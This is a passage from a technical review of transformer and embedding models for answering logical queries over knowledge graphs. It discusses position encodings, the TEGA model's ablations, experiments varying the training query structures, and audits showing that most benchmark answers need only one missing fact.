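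To compare them, Zheng and colleagues used the 25 structures that both notations can express, 13 seen and 12 unseen.

| Positions | Notation | Seen | Unseen | Missing-fact, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Nested | 57.1 | 10.0 | 4.9 |
| Absolute | Flat | 58.1 | 10.4 | 5.1 |
| Relative | Nested | 58.3 | 22.1 | 9.8 |
| Relative | Flat | 58.1 | 35.4 | 14.3 |

The four combinations of encoding and notation perform almost equally on seen structures, so an ordinary test would not have shown how they differ on unseen ones. On unseen structures, the flat notation improves the relative model by 13 points but barely helps the absolute model, so relative encoding is only part of the remedy.

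Zheng and colleagues argue that the flat form keeps logically related tokens at more consistent distances. Token counts support this. If each bracket, name and symbol is one token and commas do not count, a relation in the flat form is always two tokens before its first argument and three before its second. In the nested form, the distance depends on what lies between them. In 2u and up, the only seen structures with "or", the projection in the union's second branch starts 11 tokens after the u. In the unseen structure 2pu, each branch has an extra hop, so the distance is 17. The relative model then needs a distance vector it has never used for "or".

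The flat form also names its existential variables, so the two occurrences of e2 show directly that both facts refer to the same university. In the nested form, the model has to work this out from the brackets. The experiment changes the layout and the naming together, so either could account for part of the 13 points.

Length may matter more here than in the full benchmark. The 13 seen structures in this experiment have at most three clauses, and the 12 unseen ones have four or five. In the flat form, every unseen string is therefore longer than any seen one. In the nested form, eight unseen structures are longer than the longest seen one and four are the same length. The absolute model scores about 10 on these 12 structures, half its 20.8 on the full set of unseen structures. How badly it should fail on positions beyond the training range depends on whether its encoding is sinusoidal or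 learned. A sinusoidal encoding computes a vector for any position from a formula, whereas a learned encoding has only random numbers for positions that never occurred in training. Zheng and colleagues describe their encoding as sinusoidal in the main text, but their appendix names BertModel, a program based on BERT, and BERT uses learned positions according to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026).

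The 13-point difference also makes it more plausible that the relative transformer trailed the LSTM in Bai and colleagues' experiment because of notation. The notation experiment did not include an LSTM, so it cannot settle this.

### Pre-trained vectors for entities and relations

The main experiments start with random vectors for entities and relations and train them together with the rest of the transformer. In a variant, Zheng and colleagues took the vectors from a link predictor already trained on single facts and froze them. They tried TransE, DistMult and ComplEx as link predictors. TransE treats a relation as a shift, so Ada's vector plus the vector for WorksAt should be close to her university's vector. DistMult multiplies a fact's three vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products, and ComplEx does much the same with complex numbers.

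The table shows scores on unseen structures for the relative transformer, with the training-graph score before the slash and the missing-fact score after it.

| Vectors | FB15k | FB15k-237 | NELL995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, trained | 35.4 / 21.5 | 37.7 / 15.8 | 49.8 / 13.4 |
| TransE, frozen | 34.2 / 20.8 | 35.0 / 14.9 | 48.7 / 12.5 |
| DistMult, frozen | 37.5 / 21.8 | 39.8 / 16.1 | 51.2 / 12.9 |
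| ComplEx, frozen | 36.4 / 21.6 | 40.4 / 16.0 | 49.9 / 13.1 |

DistMult and ComplEx raise every training-graph score on unseen structures, though ComplEx adds only 0.1 on NELL995. Both lower the missing-fact score on NELL995. TransE lowers all six scores on unseen structures. Zheng and colleagues suggest that training vectors inside a transformer already amounts to training a link predictor, and a more modern one than TransE. TransE is slightly ahead on seen structures in NELL995 (68.5 against 68.0), although they say it lags consistently.

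The better vectors seem to improve the model's knowledge of facts but not its logical reasoning. On FB15k-237, ComplEx raises the score on seen structures too, from 54.8 to 58.6, and the score on unseen structures is 69 per cent of the score on seen structures with either set of vectors. That percentage should have risen if the better vectors had helped the model recombine operators.

Freezing the vectors could also contribute. *Query2Triple* compared frozen vectors with vectors trained alongside the query encoder, and the frozen ones did better even though freezing left fewer than half as many parameters to train. The missing-fact MRR on queries without negation was 27.7 with freezing and 24.5 without. Zheng and colleagues changed the source of the vectors and froze them at the same time, so their table does not separate the two effects.

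### Masks and distances on the query graph

kgTransformer and the model in *Query2Triple* both build the shape of the query graph into their attention. Relations are nodes in this graph, so "Where do winners of the Prize work?" is the chain Prize, Winner, e1, WorksAt, f. In kgTransformer, a mask sets the attention between nodes that are not neighbours to zero. Liu and colleagues took the idea from earlier work on link prediction, where such masks had improved results, and their own ablations examined pre-training and model size rather than the mask.

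*Query2Triple* instead adds a trained number to each attention score, depending on the directed distance between the two nodes. The directed distance from Prize to f is 4 steps one way, and from f to Prize 4 steps the other way. In the paper's test on NELL995, the missing-fact MRR on queries without negation was 30.2 with no information about shape, 30.5 with a mask, 31.0 with undirected distances and 31.5 with directed ones.

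Zheng and colleagues added each device to their absolute and relative transformers.

| Model | Seen | Unseen | Missing-fact, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 54.4 | 20.8 | 9.0 |
| Absolute with mask | 46.5 | 22.1 | 11.2 |
| Absolute with directed distance | 55.0 | 22.7 | 9.8 |
| Relative | 54.8 | 37.7 | 15.8 |
| Relative with mask | 51.3 | 28.3 | 13.0 |
| Relative with directed distance | 54.1 | 37.5 | 15.9 |

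Both devices improve the model with absolute positions by one or two points on unseen structures, whereas relative positions would improve it by 17. With relative positions, the directed distances make no difference, because the distances between tokens in the flat string already contain most of the same information. Researchers who tested such a device only on a model with absolute positions could easily conclude that transformers need it.

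The mask lowers the relative model's score on unseen structures by more than nine points. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the restriction to neighbours, which keeps the model from combining distant parts of a query. Having only three layers probably made this worse. With the mask, each layer moves information by one step, and the path from Prize to f takes four steps in a 2p query and six in a 3p query. A masked three-layer model therefore cannot carry information along the chain from the anchor to the answer variable, although it could still gather the information in its output token if the mask leaves that token connected to all the others. Liu and colleagues used eight layers, the depth that worked best on NELL995. The result is therefore evidence against the mask in a shallow model, and a fair test of kgTransformer's design would need more layers.

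In *What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?*, Petersen, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2026) tested a different mask on three-hop questions from MetaQA, a set of questions about films. An ordinary transformer ranked a correct answer first 12.9 per cent of the time. Adding the mask raised this to 85.4 per cent, while adding trained biases for the different types of relation, without the mask, left it at 12.9 per cent.

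The two results are compatible because the masks apply to different graphs. Petersen and colleagues masked attention using the knowledge graph, so a film's token could exchange information only with the people and things that recorded facts link to it. Three layers then follow three links, much as a database would. The mask in the other experiment applies only to the handful of symbols in the query. It adds no facts about who won what, and the query string already shows which symbols belong together.

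### TEGA

None of the borrowed devices improved the relative transformer, so Zheng and colleagues designed two of their own and called the result TEGA, for Transformer Encoder with Guided Attention. The first device refines relative encoding. In the flat form of the 2in query, the tokens have these positions:

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
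| ( | Winner | ( | Prize | f | ) | ) | & | ( | ! | ( | BirthplaceOf | ( | Rome | f | ))) |

Prize is two places after Winner, and BirthplaceOf is two places after the negation sign. Ordinary relative encoding therefore uses the same vector β₂ for both pairs, although the first pair is a relation and its argument, and the second is an operator and the fact it negates.

TEGA gives them different vectors. It sorts all tokens into six types: brackets, entities (including variables), relations, "and", "or" and "not". The vector for a pair of tokens then depends on both types as well as on the distance:

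βᵢⱼ = ω[type of i, type of j, |i − j|],

where ω is a table of trained vectors. There are two such tables, one for a vector βᴷ that changes how much attention token i pays to token j, and one for a vector βⱽ that changes what information passes between them. The full calculation is

eᵢⱼ = qᵢ · (kⱼ + βᴷᵢⱼ) / √d

aᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(eᵢₘ)

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (vⱼ + βⱽᵢⱼ),

where zᵢ is the new vector for token i. The first line splits into qᵢ · kⱼ/√d, the score of attention without positions, and qᵢ · βᴷᵢⱼ/√d, a correction for this combination of types and distance.

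For the negation sign at position 10, the correction for BirthplaceOf comes from ω[not, relation, 2] and the correction for Rome comes from ω[not, entity, 4]. If training makes the correction for BirthplaceOf 2 larger than the correction for Winner, attention to BirthplaceOf rises by a factor of e², about 7.4, relative to attention to Winner. In every structure, the flat form puts the relation and entity of a negated fact at these same distances from the negation sign, so what the model learns about them from 2in applies directly to in2p.

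Plain relative encoding could in principle learn the same distinctions, since the product qᵢ · β₂ also depends on q, which differs between a negation sign and a relation. TEGA builds these distinctions in, so the model does not have to learn them. However, its formula uses the distance between tokens but discards its direction. The f at position 5 and the f at position 15 are both five places from the negation sign and have the same type, so the sign gets the same correction for both, although only one is part of the negated fact.

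Zheng and colleagues illustrate the effect with a picture of the attention weights for a 2in query. In TEGA, the negation sign attends mainly to the tokens of the fact it negates, while in the plain relative model the attention is scattered. TEGA scores 21 to 26 per cent higher than the relative model on 2in queries across the three graphs. However, one picture doesn't test how the model works, and 2in is a structure seen in training, so this gain alone doesn't show whether TEGA generalises better to unseen structures.

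#### Reading the answer from the free variable

The second device changes which output vectors represent the query. Transformers for this task usually summarise the query with the final vector of the first token. TEGA instead uses the final vectors of the free variable f, because f stands for the answers. In a 2in query, f occurs twice, so the model has to combine two vectors into one, which is called pooling. For example, pooling (1, −2) and (3, 0) gives (4, −2) by sum, (2, −1) by mean and (3, 0) by coordinate-wise maximum.

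The paper is inconsistent about which of these TEGA uses. Its main text describes the maximum, while its appendix compares the sum with the mean and prefers the sum. TEGA's main results on FB15k and FB15k-237 exactly match the appendix's results for the sum, so the sum almost certainly produced them. The mean scores slightly lower on unseen structures, at 41.6 against 42.6 for the sum.

#### How much each part adds

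Zheng and colleagues removed the two devices one at a time on FB15k.

| Model | Seen | Unseen | Missing-fact, seen | Missing-fact, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative transformer | 48.1 | 35.4 | 32.3 | 21.5 |
| TEGA without free-variable pooling | 50.9 | 36.5 | 33.1 | 22.2 |
| TEGA without type-based vectors | 51.9 | 37.0 | 33.2 | 21.6 |
| TEGA | 55.0 | 38.8 | 34.1 | 22.4 |

Used alone, the two devices add 1.1 and 1.6 points on unseen structures, and together they add 3.4. Pooling's success may be the more surprising, because it changes only where the model's answer is read from.

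The complete model also beats the relative transformer on the other two graphs. The last column shows each model's score on unseen structures as a share of its score on seen ones.

| Graph | Model | Seen | Unseen | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | Relative | 48.1 | 35.4 | 74% |
| FB15k | TEGA | 55.0 | 38.8 | 71% |
| FB15k-237 | Relative | 54.8 | 37.7 | 69% |
| FB15k-237 | TEGA | 64.3 | 42.6 | 66% |
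| NELL995 | Relative | 68.0 | 49.8 | 73% |
| NELL995 | TEGA | 75.0 | 56.6 | 75% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that TEGA substantially improves both performance and generalisability. It clearly improves performance, raising the score on unseen query structures from 37.7 to 42.6. But on all three graphs the gain is larger on seen structures than on unseen ones, and on FB15k and FB15k-237 the share of performance kept on unseen structures falls. Moving from absolute to relative positions barely changed performance on seen structures but added 17 points on unseen ones. That change improved generalisation, whereas TEGA mostly improves performance on the task as a whole.

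TEGA's success is also less direct evidence about what a transformer can learn from examples, because the programmers label the tokens by hand. The labels put all 237 relations in one class, all 14,505 entities and the variables in another, and each operator in a class of its own. The pooling device also builds in the fact that f marks the answer. A plain transformer has to infer all this. The labels do not define the operators, so TEGA still has to learn from queries and answers that "not" excludes something. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on labels as a limitation and call for methods that can handle operators absent from the training data.

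### Why missing-fact scores hardly move

On FB15k-237, TEGA raises the missing-fact score only from 15.8 to 16.0 on unseen structures and from 20.0 to 20.1 on seen structures. Across the experiments with embeddings, masks, distance encodings and TEGA on this graph, the missing-fact score on seen structures stays between 19.6 and 20.4, while the training-graph score ranges from 46.5 to 64.3. Handling "and" and "not" better can help a model use the facts it has stored, but it doesn't help the model predict missing facts, such as that Rhône University is in Lyon.

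FB15k is a partial exception, where TEGA adds 1.8 points to the missing-fact score on seen structures and 0.9 on unseen ones. This may be because FB15k has near-duplicate relations, so a model that recalls the training facts more accurately has more evidence for guessing the missing ones.

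## Experiments that vary the training queries

Other researchers have kept the model fixed and varied the query structures it is trained on. This tests more directly than the ablations, which changed only the transformer, how few structures are enough for the model to generalise to unseen ones. Most of the scores in these experiments are for answers that rely on missing facts, so they depend on predicting those facts as well as on logic.

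### Chains of one to five hops

Wang and colleagues trained three versions of LogicE, an operator-by-operator encoder, on FB15k-237. The first trained only on one-hop queries, the second also on two-hop chains, and the third on three-hop chains as well. The table shows their MRR on chains of up to five hops, with italics for structures absent from that version's training.

| Test structure | Trained on 1p | Trained on 1p and 2p | Trained on 1p, 2p and 3p |
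|---|---|---|---|
| 1p | 19.36 | 19.22 | 17.81 |
| 2p | *4.98* | 9.01 | 9.45 |
| 3p | *3.95* | *7.98* | 9.59 |
| 4p | *3.17* | *7.22* | *9.52* |
| 5p | *2.93* | *7.15* | *9.32* |

Adding two-hop chains (2p) to the training set makes the largest difference. It nearly doubles the score on 2p and more than doubles it on 3p, 4p and 5p, which are still unseen in training. Adding 3p as well raises the 5p score from 7.15 to 9.32. Adding 2p alone accounts for two thirds of the total gain on 5p and nine tenths of the gain on 2p. The model trained with both additions scores about the same at every length from two hops to five.

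The first version didn't fail for lack of facts. CQD also trains only on one-hop facts, and Arakelyan and colleagues list its MRR on FB15k-237 as 11.6 on 2p and 8.0 on 3p. Those figures come from the BetaE benchmark, but its two-hop queries seem about as hard as those of Wang and colleagues, since the BetaE model scores 10.9 on one set and 9.7 on the other.

The more likely problem is the input to the second hop. In one-hop training, the projection module always starts from an anchor, a single known entity, and never takes its own output as input. A two-hop (2p) query runs the module twice, and the second run starts from an approximate set of entities. The training signal also reaches the first run, which makes its output more useful as an input. Every further hop repeats this step, and training on three-hop chains adds less because the sets reached after two hops differ from those reached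 after one mainly in being larger and less certain.

### Starting from one entity or from many

Galkin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Foundation Model for Zero-shot Logical Query Reasoning*, found the same weakness in their model UltraQuery and tested this explanation. UltraQuery computes "and", "or" and "not" with the product formulas and trains only the projection, a graph neural network. For a one-hop query, the network marks one starting entity and passes messages along the links. At the second hop, it must start from every entity that the first hop scored as plausible, weighted by that score, which never happens in one-hop training.

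The researchers took a network trained only on one-hop queries and set low intermediate scores to zero, so that later hops started from fewer entities. Across 23 datasets, this raised the average MRR on queries without negation from 24.2 to 27.9, and training on complex queries raised it to 30.9. On queries with negation, the same changes raised the average from 8.8 to 10.7 and then to 17.8. All three versions used the same formula for "not", so the improvement must come from better projections. A low score on negated queries is therefore weak evidence that a model handles "not" incorrectly.

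*Query Embedding on Hyper-relational Knowledge Graphs* (2021) reports a similar experiment with StarQE, a graph neural network that encodes the whole query at once, as a transformer does. The facts in the knowledge graph carry qualifiers, such as the degree that a graduate obtained, which narrow down the answers and raise the scores. The table shows MRR for four training sets, again with unseen structures in italics.

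| Training structures | 1p | 2p | 3p | 2i | 3i | ip | pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1p | 26.8 | *6.8* | *19.7* | *56.2* | *74.4* | *9.6* | *39.8* |
| 1p, 2i | 32.0 | *10.1* | *27.9* | 61.5 | *86.3* | *3.7* | *53.6* |
| 1p, 2p, 3p, 2i, 3i | 33.0 | 42.0 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 83.5 | *44.2* | *67.0* |
| All seven | 31.0 | 44.1 | 53.0 | 63.1 | 83.8 | 55.2 | 71.5 |

StarQE handles intersections fairly well after training only on single hops, but it needs to train on chains to answer them. This may be partly because chains contain existential variables, which 1p and 2i queries lack. StarQE represents all existential variables with the same starting vector, so a model trained only on 1p and 2i queries has to answer 2p queries with an untrained vector. Its failure on 2p queries is therefore weak evidence that it can't combine operators.

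The last two rows also include the fully trained model's score, a control that most tests with held-out structures lack. With the five Query2Box training structures, StarQE reaches 80 per cent of its fully trained score on ip and 94 per cent on pi, so five well-chosen structures are almost enough for these two.

### When extra structures hurt

Adding 3p to LogicE's training set lowers its score on 1p from 19.22 to 17.81. Wang and colleagues found a similar but much smaller trade-off for intersections. Adding 3i to training on 1p and 2i raised the score on 3i from 41.7 to 42.7 and on 4i from 52.4 to 52.7, but lowered the score on 2i from 32.2 to 32.0. They conclude that more structures don't always help, and leave the cause open. StarQE is a clearer case, as adding 2i to its one-hop training lowers its score on ip from 9.6 to 3.7.

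One possible cause is that a module of limited size fits each kind of input less well when it has to handle more kinds. Another is that each structure gets a smaller share of the training steps. Training on complex queries can also damage what a model has learned about single facts. When Arakelyan and colleagues fine-tuned all of CQD's link predictor on such queries, MRR on 2i was 22.8, compared with 34.5 when they froze the link predictor and trained only an adjustment to its scores. They suspect catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier.

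However, the harm is not inevitable. The LogicE model trained on all ten BetaE structures scores 20.7 on 1p, 10.7 on 2p and 10.2 on 3p, higher than any of the three versions trained only on chains. The differences on 2i and 4i could also be due to chance, because they are small and Wang and colleagues give only one score for each setting.

The number of structures is therefore a poor measure of how limited a training set is. For LogicE, 2p introduces a new kind of input and improves performance on every longer chain, whereas 3i adds almost nothing once the model has trained on 2i. A few of Zheng and colleagues' 23 training structures could account for most of the benefit, but their experiments do not show which ones.

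### Models with the logic built in

CQD needs far less training data because its logical operators are fixed. On FB15k, Arakelyan and colleagues count about 960,000 one-hop training instances for CQD, compared with 65 million for the five query structures that Query2Box uses. CQD still ranked 68.0 per cent of correct answers in the top three, against 48.4 per cent for Query2Box. Its lead was much smaller on FB15k-237, at 29.0 per cent against 26.8. CQD answered each query in less than 50 milliseconds.

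CQD-A, the adapted version of CQD, learns to rescale the link predictor's scores. It trains only on 2i, 3i, 2in and 3in queries, which have no existential variables and so need no search during training. Its average MRR over 14 structures and three graphs is 35.1, compared with 34.4 for GNN-QE, the previous best. The whole lead comes from NELL995, where CQD-A's average is 3.5 points higher, while GNN-QE is slightly ahead on the other two graphs.

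Arakelyan and colleagues describe the four structures as at most 30 per cent of the training data, though the counts in their paper give 40 per cent. On FB15k-237, training CQD-A on only 1 per cent of these queries, about 3,290, lowered its average MRR by 2.2 points. Training it on 1,496 queries from the single structure 2i lowered it by 2.9. So few examples are enough because the adjustment has only about 4,000 trainable parameters and the logical operations are already built in. GNN-QE, trained on the same 2i queries and all the one-hop queries, scored 5.4 on 2p, against 11.8 for CQD-A. Fixed formulas for "and" and "or" evidently don't make up for a projection that has never been trained on a chain.

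UltraQuery applies its training most widely. It describes each relation by how it connects with the others, for example whether one tends to start where another ends, rather than using vectors for particular entities or relations. This lets it answer queries about a graph it has never trained on. Galkin and colleagues took a network pre-trained on link prediction and trained it on ten query structures from FB15k-237 for 10,000 steps of 32 queries, which took two hours on four graphics processors. They then applied it to 22 other datasets.

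Averaged over all 23 datasets, UltraQuery scores 30.9 on queries without negation, against 19.6 for the best available baselines. But on 11 of those datasets, the only baseline is a simple heuristic that scores 1.4. A fairer comparison uses the nine datasets where GNN-QE had trained on the relations in question. There UltraQuery, which had no training on those graphs, scores 31.2 without negation and 13.9 with it, somewhat below GNN-QE's 32.8 and 17.6.

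Training on more graphs had mixed effects, as did training on more structures. Adding training queries from NELL995 raised UltraQuery's score on the 11 new graphs from 28.0 to 31.0 for queries without negation, but lowered it from 19.3 to 18.7 for queries with negation.

The next table compares the models on the 14 BetaE structures. The scores are average missing-fact MRRs over FB15k, FB15k-237 and NELL995.

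| Model | Training on complex queries | Without "not" | With "not" | Main work at answering time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConE | Ten structures, each graph | 33.5 | 9.0 | Running the modules once |
| CQD | None | 36.4 | Not supported | Beam search |
| CQD-A | Four structures, each graph | 42.8 | 21.3 | Wider beam search |
| GNN-QE | Ten structures, each graph | 42.8 | 19.5 | A pass over the graph at each hop |
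| UltraQuery | Ten structures, FB15k-237 only | 41.1 | 24.0 | A pass over the graph at each hop |
| QTO | None | 46.8 | 25.9 | Calculation with precomputed scores |

The best model, QTO, trains on no complex queries, but it needs a score for every possible fact, or about 300 billion scores on FB15k. Galkin and colleagues report that computing them took eight hours, even after heavy pruning to fit a 24-gigabyte processor. CQD-A also searches more widely than the original CQD, with between 512 and 8,192 candidates instead of at most 256. An encoder such as ConE, or a transformer, does most of its computation during training and then answers each query without a search.

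These comparisons favour models with built-in logic because all 14 structures suit set operations and none has more than three facts in its original form. On Zheng and colleagues' 32 unseen structures, CQD scored lower than every transformer with relative or rotary position encodings. UltraQuery's result on FB15k is also a weak test of transfer, because UltraQuery was trained on FB15k-237, a reduced version of FB15k.

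### Other ways to limit the training data

In *Soft Reasoning on Uncertain Knowledge Graphs*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models on five basic query structures, using graphs in which every fact has a confidence between 0 and 1. Each condition in a query can have a minimum confidence and a weight for its importance. For example, an employer might insist on strong programming skills and give less weight to leadership.

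The training structures were 1p, 2p, 2i, 2in and 2il. The 2il structure is a pair of conditions, one of which has an unanchored variable. The test added seven more structures, including ip, inp, 2m and up. Fei and colleagues compared ConE, extended to take the new numbers as input, with their own method, SRC, which applies fixed formulas to the output of a link predictor. They measured how well each model's ranking agreed with the correct one, from 0 for no agreement to 100 for perfect agreement.

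| Graph | ConE, five training structures | ConE, seven unseen | SRC, same five | SRC, same seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPI5k (proteins) | 30.3 | 31.0 | 60.2 | 53.9 |
| O*NET20k (jobs and skills) | 39.5 | 35.3 | 66.1 | 50.0 |

Fei and colleagues write that ConE struggles with new and more complex structures. It does score low on some, such as inp on O*NET20k, but the averages suggest that novelty is a small part of its problem. Its main disadvantage is that it ranks answers much less accurately than SRC on both trained and new structures. SRC in this basic form is not trained on any query structures, so both groups are equally unfamiliar to it, yet its score drops by a larger share than ConE's between the first group and the second.

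ConE generalised less well to unfamiliar numbers than to unfamiliar structures. Fei and colleagues trained it on queries with minimum confidences and random importance weights. On another ranking measure, with a maximum of 100, it scored 42.2 on similar queries but only 7.5 when the minimums were zero. A training set that covers the right structures can therefore still be too narrow in other respects.

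Some recent work limits the number of entities instead. Kharbanda, Cochez and colleagues (2026) train *InductWave* on a smaller graph than the one they test it on, so it has to handle entities that were absent from training. The model adds information about each entity's surroundings to a network like GNN-QE's. It performs about as well as earlier models while using half as many layers, which reduces the memory needed for graphs with millions of entities. The approach saves training data and computing time, but the paper does not test whether fewer query structures would be enough.

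New structures and new relations are also difficult in different ways, which an overall score can hide. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) introduces a question set that separates these difficulties. The supporting facts form 27 different shapes, and each applicable combination of a shape and a kind of novelty has at least 45 test questions.

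### The chain experiment with a transformer

None of the transformer studies discussed so far includes the full chain experiment. The closest is Tsang and colleagues' test of the transformer LSGT on hypergraphs. Before training on 3p queries, LSGT scored 74 per cent of what it scored on them after training. The corresponding figure for LogicE is 83 per cent, but LogicE was tested on a different graph and trained on fewer query structures.

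A full version would train a transformer on 1p and 2p and test it on chains of three, four and five hops. If its scores declined as gradually as LogicE's, that would be good evidence that it had learned projection as a repeatable step. A sharp drop beyond two hops would suggest that it had learned a separate routine for each length. Adding 3p to the training set would then show whether training on one more length fixes the problem or only moves the drop to four hops.

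In Zheng and colleagues' flat form, a 3p query contains the variable e2, which occurs in neither 1p nor 2p queries, so the transformer would fail partly because it had not been trained on that symbol, as may have happened with StarQE. Drawing variable names at random from a larger set during training would avoid this. The total number of training queries should also stay the same, so that extra structures do not bring extra data. The test should also score answers that follow from the training graph, because LogicE's scores on answers that depend on missing facts mix errors of logic with wrong guesses about facts.

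## Audits of what the test queries measure

When an answer to a three-hop question depends on missing facts, it may need one or all three, and the standard benchmarks do not distinguish these cases. In *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?*, Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues (2024) counted the missing facts and found that nearly all such answers need only one. They then built harder test sets, which Brunink and colleagues used to compare trained models with simple counting.

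### One missing fact or several

The 2p question "In which cities does Ada work?" has the answer Lyon, which follows from two facts, WorksAt(Ada, Rhône University) and LocatedIn(Rhône University, Lyon). If only the second fact is missing, a system that can look up the first needs to predict just the university's location, so the 2p question reduces to a 1p question. Gregucci and colleagues call this partial inference. If both facts are missing, the system also has to predict Ada's employer, which they call full inference.

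Some answers can be reached by several routes. Ada might also have a recorded post at a hospital whose location, Lyon, is missing. Reaching Lyon would then take only one prediction, even if both facts about Rhône University were missing. Gregucci and colleagues therefore classify each answer by the route with the fewest missing facts. The table covers the answers in the standard test sets that depend on missing facts. It shows the percentage that need one prediction and the percentage that need every fact predicted.

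| Structure | FB15k-237, one missing | FB15k-237, all missing | NELL995, one missing | NELL995, all missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2p | 98.1 | 1.9 | 97.6 | 2.4 |
| 3p | 97.2 | 0.1 | 95.6 | 0.1 |
| 2i | 96.0 | 4.0 | 94.0 | 6.0 |
| 3i | 91.6 | 0.2 | 87.4 | 0.5 |
| pi | 86.8 | 0.2 | 49.5 | 0.9 |
| ip | 96.7 | 0.1 | 96.2 | 0.2 |

The one large exception is pi on NELL995, where almost half of the answers need two predictions.

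These percentages mostly follow from how the benchmark builders split the graph. If a tenth of all facts are missing at random and every answer has a single route, both facts of a 2p answer are missing 1 per cent of the time and at least one is missing 19 per cent of the time. Of the answers with at least one missing fact, about 5 per cent therefore need two predictions. If half of all facts were missing, 33 per cent would. Gregucci and colleagues call the usual split arbitrary because the field inherited it from link prediction, where every question concerns a single fact. Real graphs can have much larger gaps. Abbasi and Heindorf (2025), in *CQD-SHAP*, cite figures showing that, of more than three million people in Freebase, only 25 per cent have a recorded nationality and only 6 per cent have any information about their parents.

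For queries with "not", Gregucci and colleagues classified only the positive facts because each model treats negation differently. Their audit therefore provides little evidence about how well the benchmarks test "not". At least one positive fact is in the training graph for 95.4 per cent of 3in answers on FB15k-237.

#### The filter on "or" queries

An answer to a union query (2u) such as "Who won the Prize or was born in Rome?" has to meet only one condition, so 2u should be about as hard as a one-hop query (1p). On FB15k-237, however, GNN-QE scores 42.8 on 1p and 16.2 on 2u. When Gregucci and colleagues removed every answer that meets just one of the two conditions, the 2u score rose to 40.7. They conclude that the standard benchmarks make union queries look harder than they are.

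For union ("or") questions, this filter keeps only entities that meet both conditions, even though meeting one is enough to be a correct answer. A model that mistook "or" for "and" could therefore do well on the remaining answers. Gregucci and colleagues applied the same rule to their harder test sets, so the union scores there are poor evidence that a model has learned "or".

### Scores when every fact is missing

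Gregucci and colleagues then scored seven models separately by the number of missing facts. One of them, CLMPT, passes messages along the query graph and uses a transformer to combine the messages that reach each node. The table shows MRR on the standard FB15k-237 queries.

| Model | 3p, overall | 3p, one missing | 3p, all missing | 2i, overall | 2i, one missing | 2i, all missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
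| GNN-QE | 11.8 | 12.0 | 4.8 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 4.0 |
| UltraQuery | 8.9 | 9.0 | 4.4 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 3.4 |
| ConE | 11.0 | 11.0 | 2.6 | 32.6 | 33.3 | 5.5 |
| CQD | 7.8 | 7.8 | 1.8 | 35.0 | 35.8 | 7.3 |
| CQD-Hybrid | 11.0 | 11.1 | 4.4 | 37.6 | 38.7 | 3.8 |
| QTO | 15.6 | 15.8 | 5.0 | 39.7 | 40.8 | 5.7 |
| CLMPT | 11.3 | 11.3 | 4.0 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 7.3 |

The overall scores are almost the same as the scores on answers that depend on only one missing fact, because these answers make up nearly the whole test. Scores fall sharply when every fact needed for an answer is missing. For five of the seven query structures examined on FB15k-237, the model with the best overall score is not the best in that case.

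The collapse on 2i could happen even if the models had learned "and". When one condition is on record, it cuts thousands of entities down to a short list, and the model only has to rank that list by the other condition. When both are missing, there is no short list, so even a model that had learned "and" perfectly would score much lower. The figures for 3p are also unreliable, because they come from about one answer in a thousand.

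#### A model that remembers every training fact

Gregucci and colleagues built the baseline CQD-Hybrid to test how well memorised facts and a link predictor could perform. It differs from CQD only in its scoring, which gives every recorded fact a score of 1 and rescales the link predictor's scores for all other facts to between 0 and 0.9. QTO also gives recorded facts the top score, but it calibrates scores more carefully and searches more thoroughly.

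This small change improved on CQD in 13 of 14 comparisons on the standard queries. On FB15k-237, for example, the ip score rose from 20.7 to 24.0. On NELL995, CQD-Hybrid also beat QTO on 3i, pi and ip. A high score on these benchmarks therefore requires little more than recalling known facts and predicting one missing link well. However, CQD-Hybrid looks up its facts, so its success does not prove that trained encoders get their scores the same way.

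Treating recorded facts as certain helps when the correct answer has one, but when both facts of a 2i answer are missing, the same change lowers the score from 7.3 to 3.8. Suppose the link predictor gives each missing fact about the correct answer 0.8, so the pair scores 0.64. A wrong candidate with one recorded fact, which counts as 1, and a score of 0.7 for the other gets 0.70 and ranks higher.

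Abbasi and Heindorf's method, CQD-SHAP, measures how much each prediction contributes to the rank of a single answer. It runs CQD on every combination of looked-up and predicted facts in the query, then averages the effect of switching each fact from lookup to prediction. This average is a Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players.

Suppose that Ada's post at Rhône University is on record but the university's location is missing. Lyon might rank 4,000th when CQD looks up both facts, 4,000th when it predicts only the first, 3rd when it predicts only the second, and 8th when it predicts both. Predicting the second fact raises Lyon by 3,997 places if CQD looks up the first and by 3,992 if it predicts the first, an average gain of 3,994.5. Predicting the first fact changes nothing if CQD looks up the second and lowers Lyon by five places if it predicts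 the second, an average gain of −2.5. The two averages add up to 3,992, the total gain from predicting both. In this example, the whole improvement comes from predicting the missing location, and also predicting the recorded post makes Lyon's rank slightly worse.

### The harder test sets

Gregucci and colleagues built new test sets, FB15k-237+H and NELL995+H, from the same graphs and splits. For each query structure, they collected 10,000 answers that need full inference and another 10,000 for each type of simpler query the structure can reduce to. The 3p set therefore has 30,000 answers, with 10,000 each for one, two and three missing facts. They limited each anchor and relation to 20 per cent of a structure's answers, whereas the United States was an anchor in 30.1 per cent of the old 3i queries on FB15k-237. They also added two structures, 4p (a chain of four hops) and 4i (an intersection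 of four conditions).

A third set, ICEWS18+H, uses a graph of political events, such as one government consulting another. Gregucci and colleagues sorted its facts by date, trained on the earliest 80 per cent and tested on the latest 10 per cent, so models must predict later events from earlier ones. This makes even single-fact (1p) queries hard. The best score on them is 16.6, compared with 46.7 on FB15k-237+H.

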